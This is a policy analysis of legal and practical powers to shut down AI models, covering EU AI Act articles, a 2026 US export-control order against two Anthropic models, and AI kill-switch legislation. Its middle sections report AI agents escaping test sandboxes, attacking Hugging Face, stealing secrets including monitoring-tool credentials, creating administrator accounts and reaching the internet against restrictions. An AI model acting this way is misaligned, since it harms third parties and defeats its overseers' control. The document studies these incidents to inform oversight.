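Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately make the system comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate", according to the European Commission's *Article 20* page. It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. The provider must do all this without waiting for an order or for harm to occur.

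The trigger in Article 20 is a breach of the Act, and a system can become dangerous without one. Suppose the water software meets every requirement but starts to misjudge demand during a drought. If the provider learns that the software now presents a risk as the Act defines it, the provider must immediately investigate the causes and inform the supervisory authorities. Article 20 does not explicitly require it to disable a system that complies. In practice, a serious fault would often also reveal a breach, for example of the Act's accuracy requirements.

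Article 20 falls into the further category that Perez identified, a duty to shut something down when a certain event occurs. It presupposes a way to disable or recall the system but doesn't require the provider to build one. If the software runs on a waterworks' own machines, the provider may have to phone the customer and ask it to press the stop button. Articles 14 and 20 therefore work best together, but Article 20 lets a provider choose the mildest measure that solves the problem. Customers whose system is old enough to be exempt from Article 14 also have no guarantee that it will stop in a safe state.

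### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The Commission, the EU's executive, can go further with general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request a provider to comply with certain duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. "Request" is a mild word for this. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes a power to require corrective measures and to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage takes over at a turnover of

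€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million.

All the largest developers with substantial sales would therefore face the percentage.

The procedure can begin with questions to the provider. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can evaluate the model. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests any measures. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

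The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. Restriction, withdrawal and recall are usually more drastic, yet the text requires only that a request for them be "necessary and appropriate". Lawfare treats these three measures as the most extreme response to a breach or a serious systemic risk. A court would probably expect the Commission to show such a breach or risk, but the provision does not explicitly require this.

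The Commission could use its option to restrict a model narrowly, for example by asking a provider to keep one version from the general public while companies continue to use it. But Article 93 does not list measures to try first, set a date on which a restriction lapses or include a rule on restarting. It also concerns a model's availability on the market, so a model withdrawn from Europe could keep running in the United States. To comply with a request limited to Europe, a provider would have to separate its European customers from the rest, and no recall would reliably reach downloaded open-weight copies.

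The European Union's Omnibus also gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over many products, such as chatbots, that companies build on their own models. These powers include withdrawing or recalling a product, and some of them come from an older law on product checks, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. The water software would usually remain under national supervision, because the Omnibus excludes critical infrastructure from the AI Office's powers here.

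This route has more explicit safeguards than Article 93. Before it formally finds a breach, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings and explain the measures it is considering. It must notify a country's national authority before restricting or withdrawing a product in that country, and it must publish its decisions on breaches. The company can ask the AI Office to reopen binding commitments after a material change in the facts. That would help a company whose product had become safe, but the AI Office would not have to agree, and the restrictions would not expire automatically.

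### Where the duties and powers fail to meet

Only Article 14 requires the ability to stop a system. Article 93 and the AI Office's powers to withdraw or recall products let regulators order action. Article 20 falls between these two types, since the provider must act without being ordered to but may choose how.

The EU AI Act's explicit duty to build a stop switch applies to high-risk systems, while the EU's main power over the most capable models comes from a different part of the Act, Article 93. That article doesn't require a provider to have rehearsed a withdrawal or to be able to isolate one function, so even a narrow request could take a whole model off the European market. For the waterworks, by contrast, the Act will require a way to stop one program safely, and the operator can use it without waiting for an official.

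The Code of Practice for general-purpose models could narrow the gap, but signing it is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that signatories undertake to reduce risks, report security incidents and take corrective measures. Providers that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. The preamble to the Omnibus describes the legal effect of such codes as limited, and a company that signs is not presumed to comply.

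### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission started by requesting information from AI companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that cannot be right for the whole batch, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received them.

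Some of the questions concerned safety, security and the monitoring of models after release, and others concerned copyright and training data, which have little to do with stopping a model. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as preliminary to a possible formal investigation.

In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the inquiry as the first test of the Act's enforcement. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. But according to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that while the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, they would apply once a model got out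 and affected the EU market.

Even on the official's broader reading, the Commission would have little power to prevent an escape, because its rules would apply only afterwards. A company could still face a penalty for poor preparation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research.

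The same people expected formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. None of these accounts mentions a request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so there is still no test of how narrowly the Commission would use Article 93.

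## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The European Commission has not yet forced a model off the market, but the United States government did so in June 2026 without any law written for the purpose. The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what American companies may sell or send abroad, to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Within hours nobody could use them, including Americans. Most customers waited more than eighteen days to regain access.

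### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work, such as finding software weaknesses before attackers do.

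Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day.

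On Friday 12 June, officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others in three calls. He argued that the jailbreak was too specific to pose the risk they feared, but did not persuade them.

The reported 90 minutes' notice refers to these calls and comes from Anthropic's side. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company says officials gave no details in the first call and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. An official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes "begging them for hours" before resorting to export controls.

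The two accounts are compatible. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Amodei at around noon. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. The 90-minute deadline applied to a request with no legal force, whereas the order took effect immediately. Anthropic had both models offline by 10 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

### An export licence as a shutdown order

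Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) adds that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explicitly order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no such licence on Friday evening, so the requirement worked as a ban.

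He could do this without an AI statute because export law covers technology in general. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Secretary restrict exports and keep a list of controlled items, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020). New restrictions are often published as rules, but the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

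The letter's ban also applied to people inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, if an American company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the US, it legally counts as an export to that person's home country. The ban therefore covered Anthropic employees who were neither US citizens nor lawful residents. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

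It is doubtful that the law extends this far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the two provisions cited in Lutnick's letter concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered foreigners from every country. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

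A more basic doubt is whether using a hosted model is an export at all, since customers receive answers but never the weights. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department might reply that a rival could copy much of a model's ability by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a machine executes, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. According to Harvard Law Review, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying should matter more for a model.

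Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework "facially plausible". He argues that model weights are clearly a technology and that some model answers might also qualify, such as those containing information needed to build tools for a cyberattack. He is less sure about a ban on all access. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

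The order was also in tension with the administration's own policy. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models before release. That executive order explicitly barred mandatory government licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

### Why Americans lost access too

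Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An access key identifies the paying customer, but often not the person using the model. Suppose an insurer in Chicago has built Fable 5 into the software that 2,000 employees use to process claims. Anthropic sees only one customer with one key, so it can't tell which requests come from the insurer's Canadian accountant, and the insurer may not have connected its personnel records to the software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that some requests come from autonomous agents and other automated systems, so checking people when they log in would not be enough.

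Blocking internet addresses outside the United States would have been much quicker, but it would not have satisfied the letter, which also covered foreigners inside the country, such as the Canadian accountant in Chicago. Much of the harm to American customers therefore resulted from the deemed-export theory. If that theory was wrong, as the Harvard essay suggests it may have been, the department had no authority over foreigners inside the country. Anthropic might then have complied by blocking foreign locations, and the Chicago insurer could have kept its software running.

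Lack of time explains the shutdown of Mythos 5 better than that of Fable 5. Anthropic knew which organisations used Mythos 5 and could in principle have asked each to exclude its foreign employees, but that would have taken longer than an evening, and some might have been unable to do it. When the department partly relaxed the order two weeks later, it avoided this problem by approving organisations and letting their foreign employees use the model. The order was broad partly because Lutnick had chosen a category of people that Anthropic could not identify.

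The shutdown was also narrower because Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available to everyone, so most customers had something to switch to.

### What the government feared

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain how. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said publicly that a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak made Fable 5 usable as a cyberweapon, and that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to fix anything.

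Officials had other worries, and the jailbreak may only have prompted them to act. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had already obtained access. Anthropic says the White House never raised this with the company. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved 111 organisations for an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China.

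The two sides also disagree about whether the government had accepted the release. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause it (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic says it received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5 (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026).

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic disputed the danger on the first night. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a demonstration had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. It warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases in the industry, since probably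 no developer can prevent such jailbreaks entirely.

By 30 June the company had more evidence. Its first statement had not mentioned that, in one case, Fable 5 found a vulnerability and also wrote code showing how to exploit it. But every other model Anthropic tested on the same task produced the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities.

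The company ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The government says it also ran tests, but it has not published comparable results.

On this evidence, Anthropic was probably right that Amazon's examples gave an attacker little that was not available elsewhere. That does not fully answer the officials' concern, because they also had to consider what else the technique might unlock. The model behind Fable 5 was much better at hacking than Haiku 4.5, and the technique might have produced something worse with different software. Anthropic replies that the technique got through only requests in its "safety margin", which are probably harmless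 but blocked as a precaution. An outsider would need the full test results to check this.

### How access came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. A US official says in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that Anthropic wanted to show it had already dealt with the problem. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, considered Anthropic's changes inadequate and asked for more.

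In a letter on Friday 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Read literally, this meant those employees could use the version with fewer safeguards but not the public one. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

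He lifted the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, and it says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, the original order is harder to justify.

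Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and notify the government.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
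- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The company presents these commitments partly as a continuation of existing work, but Lutnick treated some of them as conditions. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Anthropic agreed to cooperate on security protocols for Mythos, Fable and future releases, and that the department may reimpose the licence requirement if the company breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

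### What users lost

The shutdown seems to have left the models intact. Fable 5 was back online less than a day after Lutnick lifted the controls. The outage had lasted more than eighteen days, and almost all of that time went to negotiating, testing and improving safeguards while officials decided whether to allow a restart.

The restored service blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging because of the new classifier. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait a little longer for access. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other domestic and foreign partners, although export controls no longer prevented this.

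The interruption most harmed people who had built on the new models straight away. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, said Fable 5 was integral to its platform (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Organisations using Mythos 5 to protect their own systems lost their best tool, some for two weeks or more.

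Most users probably lost little, since Fable 5 had been available for only three days and they could return to whatever they had used before. The same order would do far more damage if it applied to a model that hospitals had relied on for a year. Greenberg Traurig warns that even a switch to Opus 4.8 could require a company to check the replacement against its own policies, contracts and industry rules.

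### What review the company had

Anthropic had no hearing before the order took effect, and the letter did not include the specific evidence for it. The company could apply for licences through the bureau's ordinary online system. The requirement would have remained until the bureau revised or withdrew it. The same department imposed the order, ran one of the bodies that tested the fixes, and chose when to lift the controls. It would also have decided on any licence.

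Lutnick also did not need formal agreement from elsewhere in government. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that this letter had not gone through interagency review. He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he referred to CAISI.

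Anthropic complied and negotiated. The first known court challenge came from a customer, Legion, which asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's powers. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms that Legion dropped the case once access returned. The court therefore did not rule on whether using a hosted model is an export, and the department could rely on the theory that it is again.

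House members had also asked for the legal basis, factual findings and technical evaluations behind the order in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). A sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act has also cited the episode. None of this gave Anthropic a way to have the order reviewed while its models were offline.

### Missing controls or an easy target

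Anthropic may have shut the models down worldwide because it lacked a more precise control. With a reliable nationality check, it could have obeyed Lutnick's letter and continued to serve Americans. The letter gave him no power over American customers in the United States, so a working check would have limited its effect, even if he wanted a broader shutdown.

Lutnick apparently did want both models taken offline. Officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 altogether before they turned to export law. One told Axios that night that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. After reading the letter, Amodei realised that both models would have to come down and called Lutnick, who told him that this was the goal, according to Axios. Its source is an unnamed US official who might have wanted the outcome to look deliberate,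 but the account fits the earlier request. If Anthropic had kept its American customers online, officials would probably have pressed it again or looked for another legal power.

Restricting what the model does would have suited the officials' stated concern better than restricting who uses it. Anthropic's classifiers already did this, but the officials no longer trusted them. Anthropic later explained that it can adjust the safety margin, so it might still have offered to block far more cybersecurity requests for a few weeks, which would have kept Fable 5 available for translation or tax questions. Officials would have had to agree to this before sending the letter, and they would have needed a quick test that both sides trusted. The industry had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google only afterwards.

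The rival explanation is that the order appealed to officials because a hosted model is easy to stop. Anthropic took the models offline in less than five hours, without a specially mandated switch. A letter would have achieved little if the weights had already been on thousands of other people's computers. The legal procedure was just as convenient, since Lutnick could act privately and on the same day.

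There is no direct evidence that the ease of shutting down a hosted model motivated anyone. The officials first spent an afternoon trying to persuade Anthropic, and they had never before used export controls to stop a commercial model, although hosted models had been just as easy to shut down for years. Their distrust of Anthropic and their fear of this model's hacking abilities explain the timing better, though the ease of a shutdown let them act on those concerns by nightfall.

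In June, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). OpenAI objected to making this process the long-term default. A congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

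## The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's pauses of its own training

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts other developers' models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source on 20 July and moved to contain them. OpenAI first had to discover that its own models were doing harm, whereas in June officials already knew which models they wanted offline, and Anthropic took them down in less than five hours.

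The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what they could do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents joined the attack. Nearly all ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers with more safeguards.

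### Finding out what to stop

OpenAI gives exact times in its technical report on the incident. Hugging Face's servers first disclosed internal data to an agent at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The alert that led to OpenAI's response came at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37 the same day. The two intervals were:

- from the first disclosure to the alert: 8 days, 7 hours and 25 minutes
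- from the alert to the first stops: 5 hours and 34 minutes

Detection therefore took about 36 times as long as beginning to stop the runs. The alert concerned suspicious activity inside OpenAI, and nobody connected it with Hugging Face until the next day. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the attack. Attributing the attack took about nine days from its start and depended on both companies' records.

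By then, the attack on Hugging Face was over. Many agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same time, about 01:30 on 12 July. METR suspects that an external process killed them but does not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI's shutdown did, however, end a further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from OpenAI's systems. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, which is a good reason to keep shutdown controls where agents cannot reach them. After stopping the runs, staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

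Shutting down every version of the research model took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that model family had been shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model and its derivatives. It later found another, little-used checkpoint from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. Measured to that date, containment took ten days, slightly longer than detection. The late discovery suggests that OpenAI did not have a complete list of what it had to stop. Without such a list, it would have been hard to meet a duty like SB 1047's, which covered every derivative under the developer's control.

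These times come from OpenAI's account. METR examined what the agents did, but OpenAI's response was outside the scope of its investigation.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI presumably could have stopped the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to the cybersecurity test. The people on call misjudged the danger and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings.

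OpenAI briefly paused cybersecurity tests in early July. After the agents' activity caused an outage, staff discovered on 5 July that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and METR dates the first new runs in its data to about 21:00 UTC that day. Agents reached the public internet again about three hours later, at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

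That pause was short and easily reversed, but the restart made the attack possible. Staff had fixed the weakness they knew about, and agents then found another. OpenAI also acknowledges that the leaders of incident response had not understood why it mattered that the agents were communicating with one another.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. This is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own estimate, made after the fact, and an alert would have helped only if staff had then stopped the runs. OpenAI is therefore also clarifying who may pause work and who may approve a restart. It is building tools to stop tests of a particular type of agent or task, and a system that can end a test if the staff on call do not respond. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after the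 attack. Whether it would cover a model still in testing depends on its definitions.

### What OpenAI paused

After OpenAI identified the agents, its first pause covered its most advanced models in research clusters, where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company soon restored a restricted way to execute code. It then reviewed each kind of work separately, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

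OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward when it does well. The table lists the earlier pause in July and the one that followed another incident in September.

| What OpenAI stopped | Length of the pause | What it did before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests | 5 to 7 July | Fixed the known weakness |
| Research use of its most advanced models with code execution or internet tools | Varied by type of work | Reviewed each type of work and added controls where needed |
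| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Strengthened and attacked its own research systems, and expanded monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Put new safety and security requirements in place |
| Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Tested its defences further and fixed the weaknesses it found |

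During the summer pauses, OpenAI held back its largest training run but continued smaller runs and tests, and customers could still use its released models. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* fairly calls the pause "narrower than the word implies". Some work on Astra, the company's next model, continued under the strictest controls, while much of it waited for more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety research to those systems first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company was still holding back some smaller experiments after the largest run restarted.

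OpenAI made these decisions itself. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official says the company "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if models' capabilities outstripped "the pace of safety and alignment" (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). The Hugging Face attack was one reason for the slowdown, and another was early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's critical threshold for cyberattack capability.

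### The September stop

On 20 September, an agent in another training run reached the live internet despite OpenAI's restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

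In September, stopping the problem took roughly ten times as long as detecting it, whereas in July detection had taken far longer than starting to stop it. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing an alarm or pausing the activity applied here, staff missed it by about two hours. The harm was slight, but the delay shows that a company can have a shutdown mechanism and clear instructions and still fail to use them on time. A law requiring shutdown capability would need to include realistic tests of both.

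OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing further red-teaming (attacking its own defences to find weaknesses). Teams of AI agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

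This was a better basis for restarting than OpenAI had in early July, when it had repaired one weakness and agents had promptly found another. But OpenAI still decided for itself when its defences were good enough. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that an earlier pilot review had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

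### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic's post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, says the training pause covered only higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning. Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

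Anthropic chose this pause itself and disclosed it only afterwards. On 14 August, it had said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. It may already have paused some higher-risk training by then. This would be consistent with the statement, because a company can stop one kind of training without stopping all work on its most capable models. But outsiders could not have learned from the statement how much training was still running.

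Neither company had an enforceable duty to pause. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026. Without an enforceable duty, a company could choose not to pause next time, when a competitor may be closer behind.

### How reversible the pauses were

OpenAI's pauses are evidence that a developer can stop its own training and continue later, as saved checkpoints should allow. Training on models intended for release resumed after two weeks, and the September pause lasted 11 days. The 28 August restart is weaker evidence because OpenAI had called the work its "largest planned" run, so the run may have barely begun before the pause, or not begun at all.

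The pauses were also expensive. OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays" from meeting its new security standards, though it gives no total. It estimates that monitoring, which continues after the restart, requires additional computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference being monitored.

OpenAI chose not to restart everything. It moved the checkpoints of the research model behind most of the July attack from their original locations into restricted storage. Because it kept the weights, it could presumably run the model again. It also decided not to resume training the model involved in the September incident. In both cases, the company could stop one model for a long time or permanently while other work continued.

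OpenAI could end the pauses without anyone's permission because no official had ordered them. That made them easier to reverse than the June order against Anthropic, which stayed in force until officials lifted it. But the freedom to restart quickly can also be dangerous, as the restart on 7 July showed. A law could require evidence before a restart, so that neither an official nor the company had full control of the timing.

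### Models with customers

These episodes provide little evidence about the effects of shutting down a model that many customers rely on. OpenAI could pause a training run without interrupting any customer's work. It also chose what to stop and bore much of the loss itself. A government order might come at a worse time and cover more, and customers would bear much more of the loss.

GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to providing such a test, since it took part in the attack and was available to the public. OpenAI stopped the test runs, but Sol remained in use, and METR's investigators used it to analyse the agents' records. OpenAI argues that the safeguards on the public version would have detected the dangerous activity. If so, it was sensible to stop only the test runs, but as a result nobody learned how well customers would cope without Sol.

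OpenAI announced monitors for Astra that can stop a customer's task without shutting down the model. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through a customer's own software will stop. OpenAI warns that the monitors will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially when an agent runs for a long time.

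## The AI Kill Switch Act in the US House

Congressman Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill, H.R. 9917, would require companies to be able to stop their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was an original cosponsor.

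The draft bill that Lieu's office posted is dated 13 July, and Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that Hugging Face had not yet told the public about the break-in. The timing still made the bill look like a response to the attack, and *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, mentions concerns that it is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The June order against Anthropic is more likely to have influenced the text. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut those models down.

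Published accounts of H.R. 9917 as introduced give the same thresholds, reporting deadline and penalties as the 13 July draft. The wording may differ in smaller ways, so the close readings below apply to the draft.

### Which companies the bill covers

The House draft covers companies that meet tests for computing, customers and revenue. Developing the AI system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, as the Secretary determines them. The company must operate the system, or a product that incorporates it, and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

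Lieu's office describes these companies as developers, but the draft doesn't require a company to have developed the system. The duty could also apply to a cloud company that sells access to someone else's model, if it earns enough from doing so. This would help with copies that the developer cannot shut down alone.

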